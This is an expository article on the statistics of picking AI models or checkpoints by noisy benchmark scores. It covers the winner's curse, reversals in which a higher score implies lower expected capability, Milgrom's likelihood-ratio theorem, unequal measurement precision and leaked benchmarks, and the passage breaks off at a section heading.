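# Choosing AI models by noisy benchmark scores, and when a higher score implies lower expected capability

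## The problem of choosing a model by its score

Developers of AI systems often produce many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest on a test. The versions may be checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training), separately trained models, or the same model with different prompts. Every test is finite and imperfect, so part of a high score is usually luck or error, and the chosen version tends to be less capable than its score suggests. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. A less familiar problem is that, over some range of scores, higher-scoring candidates may be worse on average than lower-scoring ones. Whether this can happen depends on the kinds of error in the test and on how much the candidates differ in capability.

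*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett et al., 2026) describes such a choice at Microsoft. The team took a checkpoint every 100 training steps and ran it on 19 test cases based on failures they had seen before. When a checkpoint did well, they also tested nearby ones, sometimes at every tenth step. They ran promising checkpoints on four larger benchmarks, then tested them internally, and then in experiments on users. Both models that Microsoft shipped had the highest score in their training run on the 19 cases, although scores fluctuated between nearby checkpoints and went as low as 14.

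If the 19 cases were drawn at random from a large pool of similar cases, a checkpoint that passes 90% of the pool would still pass all 19 about one time in seven. The cases also cover only part of what users want. Across nine online experiments, the 19-case score correlated at only 0.11 to 0.12 with the amount of suggested code that users accepted and kept. Gong and colleagues use the cases to screen for known failures, not to estimate overall quality. They also warn that picking candidates by their results in the user experiments can inflate the effects reported from those same experiments.

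### The additive model

A candidate's true capability, V, is the score it would get on average over endless fresh, untainted questions of the kind that matters. Its observed score, S, is the number the developer actually records. The difference between them is the error, or noise, N:

S = V + N

The error includes the luck of which questions came up, broken graders, leaked answers and any mismatch between the test and the work the model will do. Psychologists have long used the same equation for human exams, where it is called classical test theory, and they usually assume that errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with the true score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that AI benchmarks break these assumptions, because language models are sensitive to wording and a benchmark usually presents each question in only one wording. They compared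 original and reworded questions on eight tasks with seven small open models. In 38 of the 56 combinations, scores on the original wording were systematically higher or lower than on the rewordings, by as much as 15 percentage points, and running the same test again would not remove that error.

What counts as error also depends on what the developer is choosing. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores of small models' last 30 checkpoints ranged over 1.7 percentage points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. This variation is noise to a developer comparing two training recipes, but if the developer is shipping a particular checkpoint, some of it may be a real difference between checkpoints, and that part belongs in V.

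The prior is the distribution of true capability, V, across the pool of candidates before the developer sees any scores. Developers rarely know this distribution and have to estimate it, for instance from earlier training runs.

Given the prior and the distribution of errors, one can ask how capable a candidate with a score of exactly s is on average. The answer is the posterior mean, E[V | S = s]. Or one can set a pass mark b and ask how capable the candidates are, on average, that reach or exceed it. That is the cutoff mean, E[V | S ≥ b]. A developer who ships a single model usually does neither of these exactly, but scores a number of candidates and keeps the top one, which is best-of-N selection. (The N in that name counts candidates. Below, K stands for this count, to keep it apart from the error.)

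### The normal case

Suppose the true capabilities in a pool follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the test adds an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 200, of which 100 comes from real differences between candidates. The posterior mean then moves away from the pool's average by that same share, one half, of the distance that the score does:

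E[V | S = s] = 50 + ½ (s − 50)

A score of 80 implies an expected capability of 65, and a score of 90 implies 70. The score overstates expected capability by 15 points in the first case and 20 in the second, but the model that scored 90 is still the better choice.

For a normal prior with mean μ and variance σ²ᵥ, and normal errors with variance σ²ₙ, the fraction ½ becomes σ²ᵥ / (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₙ). If the error has a standard deviation of 30, the fraction drops to one tenth and the test is nearly useless, since scores of 80 and 90 imply expected capabilities of 53 and 54. But the fraction is never negative, so more noise of this kind flattens the line but never makes it slope downwards. The average capability of candidates who score at or above a cutoff also never falls as the cutoff rises. In the original example, it is about 67.5 for a cutoff of 80 and about 72.1 for a cutoff of 90.

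Calculating the effect of best-of-N selection also requires the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives this as about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. With four candidates, the winner's score averages 64.6 and its true capability 57.3. With sixteen, the averages are 75.0 and 62.5. Trying more candidates therefore produces a better model on average, but it also raises the average overstatement from 7.3 points to 12.5. Hu and Tang derive the general formula for systems that rewrite their own instructions, and they allow for an error that all candidates share because they face the same questions. This error shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins.

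### Overstatement, wrong winners and reversals

It is easy to run together three different claims about a winning score.

One problem with choosing the top-scoring model is that its score tends to be higher than its true mean score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines this bias for leaderboards as the expected gap between the two. In the paper's setting, each model's score is unbiased on its own, but ranking the models by score creates the bias because a lucky model is more likely to end up on top.

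Another problem is that the winner may not be the best candidate in the pool. In the example with sixteen candidates, the best one's capability averages 67.7, about 5 points higher than the winner's. When two candidates score 80 and 90, the one that scored 80 is more capable about 31% of the time. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, make the same point about auctions, where the winning bidder may only be the most optimistic one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a case from model training in which the ranking from a 36-question evaluation changed when Verma enlarged the evaluation to 500 questions.

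*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates these two matters by comparing the winner's estimate with its own true value and with the true value of the best option. In the example, the gaps are 12.5 and 7.3 points. The 5.2-point difference is what the developer loses because it can't identify the best candidate.

Both claims are true in the normal case, and the developer should still pick the model with the top score, since no other choice based on the scores alone has a higher expected capability. This advice fails only if there is a reversal, meaning that a higher score implies a lower expected capability. Evidence that leaderboard scores are inflated, or that a winner lost its lead on a second test, does not establish a reversal.

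A reversal requires a different sort of error. Suppose the true capabilities in a pool are spread evenly between 60 and 70, and the test records them perfectly except for a grader fault that adds 30 points to one candidate in a hundred and subtracts 30 from another, regardless of capability. The error averages zero and is usually absent. A candidate that scores 70 has a capability of 70. A candidate that scores 95 has a capability of 65, and one that scores 90 has a capability of 60, the lowest in the pool.

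Here, considering more candidates can lower the winner's average capability. With ten candidates, the average is about 68.7, because the fault probably hasn't raised any of their scores. With a hundred, it has probably raised at least one candidate's score, and that candidate wins, so the average drops to about 67.3.

### Score reversals and cutoff reversals

A score reversal is a range of scores over which the posterior mean falls as the score rises. A cutoff reversal, which Lagziel and Lehrer call a screening bias, is a range of cutoffs over which the cutoff mean falls as the cutoff rises. The faulty grader causes both. A pass mark of 69 admits candidates with an average capability of about 69.1, nearly all of them correctly graded. At a pass mark of 90, only candidates whose scores the fault has raised get through, and their average capability is 65, the same as the whole pool's.

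A cutoff reversal requires a score reversal somewhere. Lagziel and Lehrer show that raising a cutoff lowers the average exactly when the newly excluded candidates were better, on average, than those that remain. The excluded candidates all have lower scores, so they can be better on average only if the posterior mean falls somewhere as the score rises.

The converse does not hold. A test might have three possible scores, 60, 70 and 80, with posterior means of 50, 45 and 70. This is a score reversal, because the posterior mean falls from 50 to 45 as the score rises from 60 to 70. Whether the cutoff mean also falls depends on how many candidates get each score.

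| Score or cutoff | Posterior mean at that score | Cutoff mean, equal numbers at each score | Cutoff mean, ten candidates at 60, ten at 70, one at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 55 | 48.6 |
| 70 | 45 | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If equal numbers of candidates get each score, the strong candidates at 80 outweigh the dip in capability at 70, so the average capability of those who pass rises with each increase in the pass mark. If only one candidate scores 80, raising the pass mark from 60 to 70 lowers that average. A developer who looks only at these averages could therefore miss a score reversal.

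*Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) starts from one kind of score that has a score reversal and constructs a second kind with a different error. Learning that a candidate passed a cutoff on the second kind is exactly as informative as learning its exact score on the first, so the second kind has a cutoff reversal. The construction does not imply that every test with a score reversal also has a cutoff reversal, although the note's title might suggest it.

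### What a bounded prior means

A prior is bounded if true capability cannot lie outside a finite range. Any pass rate meets this condition, since it must lie between 0% and 100%. The normal prior used above therefore cannot be exactly right for a pass rate, but with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 it puts almost no probability outside that range. Treating the error as independent of true capability is a rougher approximation, because luck cannot raise the score of a model that truly passes every question.

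Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, proved that whenever the models in a pool differ in capability and that capability is bounded, some distribution of errors makes a higher score imply lower expected capability. Lagziel and Lehrer have a matching theorem for cutoffs. Both results show that such errors could exist, but leave open whether an actual benchmark has them.

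The true accuracies of candidates from a single training recipe usually span far less than the full range from 0 to 100%. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared the checkpoints within each of 75 training runs. The median gap in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points, and some of that gap may be measurement error, since these were observed scores. If the candidates in such a run truly differ by only a few points, a score 20 points above the rest must be mostly error. What the developer should infer from it then depends on whether some candidates are more likely than others to have errors that large. If all are equally likely to, the extreme score carries almost no information, and the best estimate of that candidate's capability falls back towards the pool average, below the estimate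 for a more ordinary good score.

Developers can only estimate the range of capability a training recipe will produce, whereas a pass rate always lies between 0% and 100%. A change in the data or the reward can produce a model far better than others from the same recipe, and a developer who treated the usual range as a hard limit would reject it.

### Evidence that bears on reversals

Proofs can establish which combinations of prior and error permit a reversal, but researchers still have to find out which combination a given test has. Leaderboard corrections estimate how much the top scores overstate capability. Xu and colleagues' method, for example, repeatedly redraws the test questions and ranks the models again. Such estimates cannot reveal a reversal on their own, because top scores can greatly overstate capability even when expected capability rises steadily with score. Controlled experiments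 test for a reversal more directly. Hu and Tang, for example, scored every candidate, selected or not, on 600 questions that were not used for selection, so score and capability can be compared across the whole pool. Retests of published models on fresh questions are closer to the choices that developers and buyers face, though the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. Individual cases of leaked answers or exploited graders can prove that large errors happen, but they give little idea of how common such errors are.

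## When a higher score must mean higher expected capability

With some kinds of error, a higher score never implies lower expected capability, whatever the pool of candidates. A developer whose test has only such errors can pick the top scorer without knowing the prior. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives the condition that such a test must meet. The paper is about markets and contracts, where a firm's profit might be observed and a manager's effort hidden, but the theorem applies to any score that carries information about something hidden.

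### Milgrom's theorem

For any two levels of capability, the likelihood ratio of a score is the probability that a candidate at the higher level gets that score, divided by the probability that a candidate at the lower level does. A test has the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) if, for every pair of levels, this ratio never falls as the score rises. In the strict version, the ratio always rises.

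Milgrom proved that a higher score is better news under every prior exactly when the strict MLRP holds. The only exception is a pool whose members are all equally capable, since scores then provide no information about capability. "Better news" means that the candidate with the higher score is at least as likely to exceed any given level of capability, and more likely to exceed some levels. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and it implies a higher expected capability.

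The proof is short when a pool contains only two levels of capability, high and low. Write f(s | high) for the probability that a highly capable candidate scores s. By Bayes' theorem,

P(high | s) / P(low | s) = [P(high) / P(low)] × [f(s | high) / f(s | low)]

The first bracket describes the pool and does not depend on the score, so the odds that a candidate is highly capable rise with the score exactly when the second bracket, the likelihood ratio, rises. Expected capability rises and falls with those odds because it is the average of the two capability levels, weighted by their probabilities.

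For example, suppose the capability levels are 50 and 60 and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 10. The likelihood ratio of the higher level to the lower is 1 at a score of 55, and each further 10 points multiplies it by about 2.7. If the ratio instead decreased from one score to a higher one, a pool containing only those two levels would have a score reversal. A test must therefore satisfy the MLRP to rule out score reversals in every pool.

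The MLRP is also enough when there are many levels. Any level divides the pool into candidates above it and candidates at or below it. In every pair with one candidate from each group, a higher score shifts the odds towards the one above. So, for every level, a higher score raises the total probability of being above it.

Milgrom extended the theorem from exact scores to ranges. Under the strict MLRP, learning that a score lies between 80 and 90 is better news than learning that it lies between 70 and 80, and passing a high cutoff is better news than passing a low one. Lagziel and Lehrer point out that a cutoff reversal can therefore occur only if the MLRP fails.

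The theorem applies to a fixed test and every possible pool. Chambers and Healy instead fixed a bounded prior and looked for an error distribution that would cause a reversal. A developer has one test and one pool, for which the MLRP is sufficient but not necessary to rule out a reversal. If the MLRP fails, some pool would show a reversal, but the developer's own pool may not.

### Errors that are independent of capability

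In the additive model with independent error, a candidate of capability v scores s when the error is exactly s − v. The likelihood ratio then depends only on f, the density of the error, and its logarithm is

log f(s − v₂) − log f(s − v₁), where v₂ is the higher capability

As the score rises, both errors in this expression rise by the same amount. The difference never falls, for any pair of capabilities, if and only if the slope of log f never increases. A density with this property is called log-concave, because a graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. So, for independent errors, a higher score never lowers the posterior mean, whatever the prior, if and only if the error density is log-concave.

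The logarithm of a normal density is a downward-opening parabola, so normal errors pass. Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, lists the logistic and double-exponential distributions among the others that pass. The double exponential only just passes, because the logarithm of its density consists of two straight lines that meet at a peak. If a pool has capabilities of 50 and 60 and the error is double exponential, every score above 60, whether 65 or 90, implies the same expected capability.

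*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which a higher observed value can imply a lower true value. The true value is −1 or +1, the error is −10 or +10, and all four combinations are equally likely. An observed value of −9 can only come from a true value of +1, and an observed value of +9 can only come from −1. This happens even though the error is symmetric, averages zero and is independent of the true value. A higher observation can also imply a lower expected true value when errors are usually small but occasionally very large, for reasons that depend on the tails of the error distribution.

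### The condition for cutoffs

Cutoff means obey a weaker condition. A candidate of capability v passes a cutoff b if its error is at least b − v. For two cutoffs b₁ < b₂, consider the fraction of the candidates passing the lower cutoff that would also pass the higher one, at each level of capability:

R(v) = P(N ≥ b₂ − v) / P(N ≥ b₁ − v)

Raising the cutoff from b₁ to b₂ keeps a share R(v) of the candidates at each level. If R rises with v, the stricter cutoff keeps more of the capable candidates than of the weak ones, and the average goes up. To find out when R rises, take its logarithm and differentiate with respect to v:

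d/dv log R(v) = h(b₂ − v) − h(b₁ − v), where h(x) = f(x) / P(N ≥ x)

The function h is the hazard rate, which engineers use to measure how likely a machine that has lasted to age x is to fail just then. Here it measures how common errors of almost exactly x are among all errors of x or more. Since b₂ − v is always larger than b₁ − v, the derivative is never negative if h never falls. If h falls somewhere, some choice of cutoffs and two nearby levels of capability makes R lower for the better candidates, and a pool with only those two levels has a cutoff reversal. Therefore, the cutoff mean never falls, whatever the prior, if and only if the hazard rate of the error never falls.

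Every log-concave density has a hazard rate that never falls, but so do some other densities. Suppose a generous grader adds a bonus of between 0 and 20 points to every score. The bonus is three times as likely to be above 10 as below it, and all amounts within each half are equally likely. Half the candidates have a capability of 50 and half have 55. A score between 55 and 60 implies an expected capability of 52.5, but a score between 60 and 65 implies only 51.25, because a candidate with a capability of 50 reaches that range with a bonus of 10 to 15, which is more common than the bonus of 5 to 10 that a candidate with 55 needs. Yet the average capability of those who pass rises from 52.67 at a cutoff of 55 to 52.69 at 60 and 53.33 at 65. Because the hazard rate of this grader's bonus never falls, no pool of candidates has a cutoff reversal.

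### Luck in the draw of questions

The most familiar source of error in a benchmark is that a model happens to get questions it can answer. Suppose a test has n questions of one kind and a model of capability v answers each correctly with probability v, independently of the others. The number correct, k, has a binomial distribution:

P(k | v) = C(n, k) vᵏ (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k), the number of ways to choose which k questions the model gets right, is the same for every model, so it cancels in the likelihood ratio. Each additional correct answer multiplies the ratio by v₂(1 − v₁) / [v₁(1 − v₂)], which is always greater than 1. For models with true pass rates of 60% and 70%, this factor is about 1.56, so ten more correct answers multiply the ratio by about 83 in favor of the better model.

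The binomial distribution therefore has the strict MLRP, so luck of this sort cannot cause a reversal. The argument does not require the error to be independent of capability, which is impossible for a pass rate. It holds for any prior, including bounded ones, because the errors that Chambers and Healy construct for bounded priors are of a different kind. A very short test is a poor guide to capability, but if the answers are independent, 19 correct answers out of 19 are still better evidence of capability than 18.

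### Questions of unequal difficulty

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the number correct is no longer binomial. Psychometricians, who study human exams, have proved that it still has the MLRP under fairly mild conditions. Questions may differ in difficulty, but performance on all of them must depend on one underlying ability. A more able candidate must be at least as likely as a weaker one to get each question right. Among candidates of the same ability, those who get one question right must be no more or less likely than the others to get another right.

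Ghurye and Wallace first proved the result in 1959. Grayson (1988), in *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*, gave a direct proof of a special case, and Huynh (1994), in *A New Proof for Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, offered a simpler one. Ünlü (2007), in *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable*, found that Huynh had applied an inequality where its conditions did not hold. The error affected Huynh's proof but not the theorem, and Ünlü gave an elementary proof that avoids it.

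A test with two questions shows how the proof works. Let a and b be a candidate's odds of getting each question right, that is, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Then

P(1 correct) / P(0 correct) = a + b

P(2 correct) / P(1 correct) = ab / (a + b) = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

Greater ability raises a, b or both, and raising either increases both expressions. So greater ability makes each score more likely relative to the score just below it, which is the MLRP. Ünlü proves the corresponding inequality for any number of questions. A candidate's average pass rate over endless fresh questions, V, never falls as its ability rises, so the MLRP implies that the expected value of V never falls as the number correct rises.

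The same reasoning covers some grading mistakes. Suppose a grader passes a fixed share of wrong answers and fails a fixed share of right ones, and its mistakes on different questions are independent. As long as right answers are more likely to pass than wrong ones, a more capable model is still more likely to pass each question. The mistakes make the test less informative, but they cannot make a higher score imply lower expected capability.

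### Tests that lose the guarantee

A wrong entry in the answer key breaks the condition that more capable models do better on every question. Suppose a test has 19 sound questions and one whose listed answer is wrong. Strong models get 99% of the sound questions right and give the wrong listed answer 1% of the time. Weak models get 90% right and give the wrong listed answer 10% of the time. If the pool contains equal numbers of each, a model that scores 19 out of 20 has an 85% chance of being strong, but one that scores 20 has a 38% chance. The expected pass rate on sound questions is 97.6% for a model that scores 19 and 93.4% for one that scores 20. Only about one model in ninety gets full marks, but a developer who tests many candidates and keeps the best may well end up with one of them.

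Partial credit can cause a reversal even when there is one ability, the answers are independent and abler candidates do better on every question. In *Stochastic ordering using the latent trait and the sum score*, Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues (1997) give an example with two questions, each marked from 0 to 3, and candidates whose ability is normally distributed. A candidate with a total of 2 has a 53.6% chance of being above average in ability, but a candidate with a total of 3 has a 46.4% chance. Candidates almost always get either 0 or 3 on the first question, so a total of 3 usually comes from full marks there, which take only average ability. A total of 2 usually comes from the second question, where two marks are harder to earn. AI tests that add up rubric points across tasks have the same structure. However, Hemker and colleagues describe the difficulty levels in their counterexamples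 as extreme, and advise users to check whether higher totals indicate higher ability on their own test.

Memorisation is a second trait that raises scores without raising capability. Suppose that half the models in a pool can pass 60% of questions and half can pass 80%, and that one model in fifty, regardless of capability, has memorised enough of a 100-question test to get each question right with probability 95%. A score of 80 implies an expected capability of almost exactly 80%. A score of 95 implies about 70%, the average for the whole pool, because nearly every model that scores so high has memorised answers. Among models with the same capability, answers are no longer independent, because a model that gets the first twenty questions right is much more likely to have memorised the test and therefore much more likely to get the rest right.

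A grading fault does the same if it affects all of a model's answers together. If a grader mistakes a certain output format for a correct answer, a model that uses that format may pass nearly every question, whatever its capability. The theorem still holds if the grader makes just as many mistakes but they are scattered at random across questions and models.

Ünlü notes that when a score depends on several abilities, a higher total no longer guarantees higher ability, though in simulations the ordering failed only under extreme and unrealistic settings. This gives some reassurance about tests that mix, say, mathematics and reading, but less about memorisation, because a language model may have seen the answer key in training, while few human examinees know one by heart.

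### Unequal precision

The guarantee can also fail when every error is normally distributed with a mean of zero, if the test measures some candidates more precisely than others. In the same pool, with a mean capability of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the error now has a standard deviation of 2 for half the candidates and 30 for the other half. The scoreboard doesn't show which candidates are in which half.

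| Score | Chance that the candidate is from the precise half | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 56.8 |
| 65 | 54% | 58.5 |
| 70 | 36% | 58.1 |
| 80 | 6% | 54.6 |
| 90 | 0.3% | 54.1 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 55.0 |

A candidate from the precise half needs exceptional capability to score 80, but one from the noisy half needs only ordinary luck. Expected capability falls as the score rises from about 67 to about 86, because the growing likelihood that the score is mostly noise outweighs the higher number. Above that range, practically all candidates are from the noisy half, and expected capability rises again by a tenth of a point for each point of score. Raising the pass mark from 60 to 80 also lowers the average capability of those who pass from 56.7 to 54.9, which is a cutoff reversal.

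Milgrom's theorem allows expected capability to fall as the score rises here because the mixture of the two normal errors is not log-concave. Its density has a narrow peak with wide, shallow sides. Whether expected capability falls also depends on how much the two errors differ in spread. If the noisy half had an error standard deviation of 6 instead of 30, the mixture would still not be log-concave, but expected capability in this pool would rise with the score throughout.

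If the developer knew which half each candidate came from, a higher score would imply higher expected capability within each half. A lower score could imply higher expected capability only in comparisons between the halves. For example, a score of 65 from the precise half implies an expected capability of 64.4, while a score of 80 from the noisy half implies 53. The developer could handle these comparisons by ranking candidates by posterior mean.

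Vaeth shows that noisier measurement pulls estimates towards the average under much more general conditions than the normal case. The prior must be symmetric and log-concave, and the errors must be symmetric with a single peak. The ratio of the noisier error's density to the other error's density must also never fall as one moves away from zero. Then, if two candidates have the same score, the less precisely measured one has an expected capability no higher than the other's when that score is above the pool's average, and no lower when it is below.

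When precision depends on capability, an above-average score can even imply below-average expected capability. Chambers and Healy's *Updating Toward the Signal* describes a population spread evenly over a range of 22 points, in which the errors are at most 1 point for the upper half and as much as 11 points for the lower half. Someone who scores 1 point above the population average is, on average, 0.875 points below it. Expected capability never falls as the score rises in that example, but it is easy to construct one in which it does. Suppose there are equal numbers of weak candidates with a capability of 60 and strong ones with 70, and their errors are normal with standard deviations of 20 and 5 respectively. A score of 70 implies an expected capability of 68.2, but a score of 90 implies 60.0, because almost everyone who scores 90 is a weak candidate with a large positive error.

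### What unequal precision can cost

Selecting the top scorers favours candidates whose scores are noisy. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, by Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, analyses this effect for two groups that a recruiter assesses with different precision, such as job applicants from two backgrounds. If the groups have the same normal distribution of quality and the recruiter selects fewer than half of all applicants by score alone, the noisier group is always overrepresented. In the example above, about 99% of candidates who score 80 or more are from the noisy half.

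Emelianov and colleagues also proved that a recruiter who doesn't know how noisy each group's scores are can improve the average quality of those selected by taking the same proportion from each group. The pass mark of 80 admits about 8.7% of the pool. If the developer instead took the top 8.7% of each half, the average capability of those chosen would rise from 54.9 to 61.8. The developer would need to know which candidates belong to the same half, but not which half has the noisy scores.

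Azizzadenesheli and colleagues examined how bad choosing the single top scorer can be. In their model, all the candidates' values are drawn from one unknown distribution with no negative values, the errors are normal, and the chooser knows each error's standard deviation. For any such distribution and any pool of at least 46 candidates, they construct a case in which the top scorer is worth at most four times as much as the average candidate, while a better rule gets at least half the expected value of the best candidate. In this case, a few candidates have enormous errors and the rest have none. One of the noisy candidates almost always scores highest, so choosing the top scorer does little better than picking at random.

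The gap is largest when good candidates are rare. Suppose each of 1,000 candidates has one chance in 1,000 of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. If about 41 of them are noisy, then on average the top scorer is worth at most 4, while the best of the others is worth at least 316. Deducting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from each score, as earlier researchers proposed, can also fail badly, because no single multiple suits both slightly and extremely noisy candidates.

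These are worst cases, and constructing them requires errors larger than almost any value a candidate could have. Errors that large are hardly possible in a pass rate, which must fall between 0 and 100%. Still, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show that knowing the errors are normal and unbiased is not enough to justify picking the top score.

### Differing numbers of trials and votes

The original application of that model was online advertising, where a machine-learning system predicts how often people will click each advertisement. The system has more data for some groups of people than for others, so its errors are larger for some advertisements. An advertisement may have the highest predicted click rate because the system has little data on it.

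AI evaluations have the same problem when candidates get different numbers of trials. A developer may run a cheap model on hundreds of tasks and an expensive agent on ten. Leaderboards that rank models by people's votes collect more votes for some models than for others. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points after 100 votes and half a point after 10,000. Precision can also differ when every model answers the same number of questions, because the wording effects that Jo and Wilson found probably distort some models' scores more than others'.

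Take a pool whose true pass rates average 50% with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If they follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates, the posterior mean has a simple formula:

expected pass rate = (50 + number correct) / (100 + number attempted)

A model that passes 10 out of 10 tasks has an expected pass rate of 60/110, or 54.5%. It is a worse choice than a model that passes 116 out of 200 tasks (58%), which has an expected pass rate of 166/300, or 55.3%.

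This ranking depends on the prior. If every true pass rate from 0 to 100% were equally likely, the estimates would be 92% for the perfect score and 58% for the other, so the perfect score would rank higher. In Milgrom's terms, the two results are not comparable, because neither is better news than the other under every prior. Milgrom also proved that if every pair of possible results is comparable, a single number can summarise each result and have the strict MLRP. Results from tests of different lengths do not meet that condition, so no formula based only on the number correct and the number attempted can rank them correctly for every pool.

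## How a stricter cutoff can select worse candidates

Raising a pass mark can lower the average capability of those who pass, even when errors are symmetric around zero and have the same distribution for strong and weak candidates. Lagziel and Lehrer proved in 2019 that for every pool in which capability is bounded and differs between candidates, some error distribution of this kind has this effect. With the one they construct, raising the pass mark lowers the average from almost the highest capability in the pool to the average of the whole pool.

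### A journal with fallible referees

Lagziel and Lehrer introduce the result with the example of an editor choosing which papers to publish. Each paper has a true quality on a 12-point scale from D− (1) to A+ (12). Of the papers, 10% deserve a C+ (6), 40% a B− (7), 40% a B+ (9) and 10% an A− (10). At every quality level, referees grade 80% of papers correctly, 10% two grades too high and 10% two grades too low.

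| Grade given | Share of papers | Average true quality at that grade | Average true quality at that grade or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| B+ | 36% | 8.78 | 9.02 |
| A− | 8% | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| A | 4% | 9.00 | 9.20 |
| A+ | 1% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

If the editor publishes only the papers graded A or above, the top 5%, their average quality is 9.2, barely better than a B+. If the editor lowers the bar to A− and publishes the top 13%, the average rises to 9.7. No paper deserves an A, so every paper with that grade is a B+ paper that a referee overrated. The stricter bar excludes the papers graded A−, all of which are graded correctly.

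B+ papers are four times as common as A− papers, so if 10% of each are overgraded, four times as many B+ papers as A− papers end up above the bar. The average quality of published papers rises again if the editor requires an A+, because only an A− paper can get that grade, but the editor would then publish just 1% of submissions.

Lagziel and Lehrer remark that the effect is local and would survive the addition of more top papers with accurate grades, but that depends on how many are added. For every hundred papers in the example, suppose the journal also receives one that deserves an A and one that deserves an A+, and referees grade both correctly. The average is then 9.93 at a bar of A− and 9.86 at a bar of A, so the stricter bar is still slightly worse. With two extra papers of each kind, the averages are 10.12 and 10.22, so the stricter bar is better.

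### The theorem and its proof

Let M be the highest capability in the pool (strictly, the lowest number that no candidate's capability exceeds) and μ the pool's average. The theorem states that for any small positive number ε there is an error, symmetric around zero and independent of capability, and a pair of cutoffs b₁ < b₂ such that

E[V | S ≥ b₁] ≥ M − ε > μ = E[V | S ≥ b₂]

Lagziel and Lehrer call this an extreme screening bias. The lower cutoff gives the developer nearly the best group possible, while the higher one does no better than choosing at random.

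The proof uses capability rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose first that some candidates have a capability of exactly 1. For a small number δ, let the error be 1 + δ for a fraction δ/2 of candidates, −(1 + δ) for another δ/2, and zero for the rest. The two cutoffs are 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

The higher cutoff is above 1, the highest score possible without an error, so only candidates with the positive error can pass. All of them do, even those with a capability of 0. Since the error is independent of capability, the average capability of those who pass is μ, the average for all candidates.

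The lower cutoff also admits everyone with the positive error, but it admits the correctly scored candidates with capabilities of at least 1 − δ as well. The average is

E[V | S ≥ 1 − δ] = [(1 − δ) · P(V ≥ 1 − δ) · m + (δ/2) · μ] / [(1 − δ) · P(V ≥ 1 − δ) + δ/2]

where m is the average capability of candidates at or above 1 − δ. As δ shrinks, the terms with δ/2 vanish, but P(V ≥ 1 − δ) does not, because some candidates have a capability of exactly 1. The whole expression approaches 1.

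If capabilities come close to 1 but no candidate reaches it, shrinking δ also empties the top group, and the argument fails. Lagziel and Lehrer handle this case with two small numbers instead of one. They first fix a band at the top of the range, from 1 − δ₂ to 1, and then make errors of ±1 so rare that correctly scored candidates from that band far outnumber the lucky ones.

Suppose capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One candidate in 2,000 gets 100 points too many, one in 2,000 gets 100 too few, and the test measures the rest perfectly. Candidates who score at least 95 have an average capability of 97.0, while those who score at least 100 average 50. Capability also varies far more in the stricter group, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with 5.7 among those who pass the lower cutoff. Lagziel and Lehrer show that this always happens when the average capability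 of those who pass the lower cutoff is close enough to the maximum, because they then have little room to differ.

This test is excellent by the usual measure, since differences in true capability account for 98.8% of the variance in scores. The score errors that Lagziel and Lehrer consider can have arbitrarily small variance, so no overall reliability below 100% can rule out an extreme reversal. However, a developer would have to score about 2,000 candidates to expect one above the higher cutoff.

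### A leaked benchmark

A stricter cutoff can also select worse candidates when some models have seen a test's answers. Suppose that of 1,000 candidates, 900 have a true pass rate of 40% and 100 have a true pass rate of 70%. In each group, 2% of the candidates trained on leaked answers and score 95%. The others score exactly their true rate.

With no cutoff, the average true rate is 43%. A cutoff of 70 admits the 98 strong candidates without the leak, plus 18 weak and 2 strong candidates with it. The average for these 118 candidates is 65.4%. A cutoff of 90 admits only the 20 candidates with the leak, and their average is 43%, the same as the whole pool's.

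This example shows the mechanism of the theorem but does not meet its assumptions. The leak only raises scores, and it raises a weak candidate's score by 55 points and a strong one's by 25, so the error is neither symmetric nor independent of capability. An independent error could not have the same effect here, because any error large enough to lift a weak candidate above 70, which takes more than 30 points, would also lift some strong candidates above 100%.

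The rarer the leak, the further the average falls between the two cutoffs:

| Share of candidates with the leak | Number out of 1,000 | Average true rate, cutoff of 70 | Average true rate, cutoff of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 69.7% | 43% |
| 2% | 20 | 65.4% | 43% |
| 10% | 100 | 55.8% | 43% |

A rare leak barely lowers the average true rate of the group at the lower cutoff, so that average can fall further when the cutoff rises. But a developer is also less likely to encounter a rare leak. If 2% of candidates have the leak and the developer keeps the top scorer, the winner's average true rate rises from 43% with one candidate to 58.6% with eighteen, then drops to 46.6% with a hundred. If only 0.1% have it, the average with a hundred candidates is 67.4%. The size of the fall between two cutoffs is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer stands to lose, which depends as much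 on the number of candidates.

### Smoother errors

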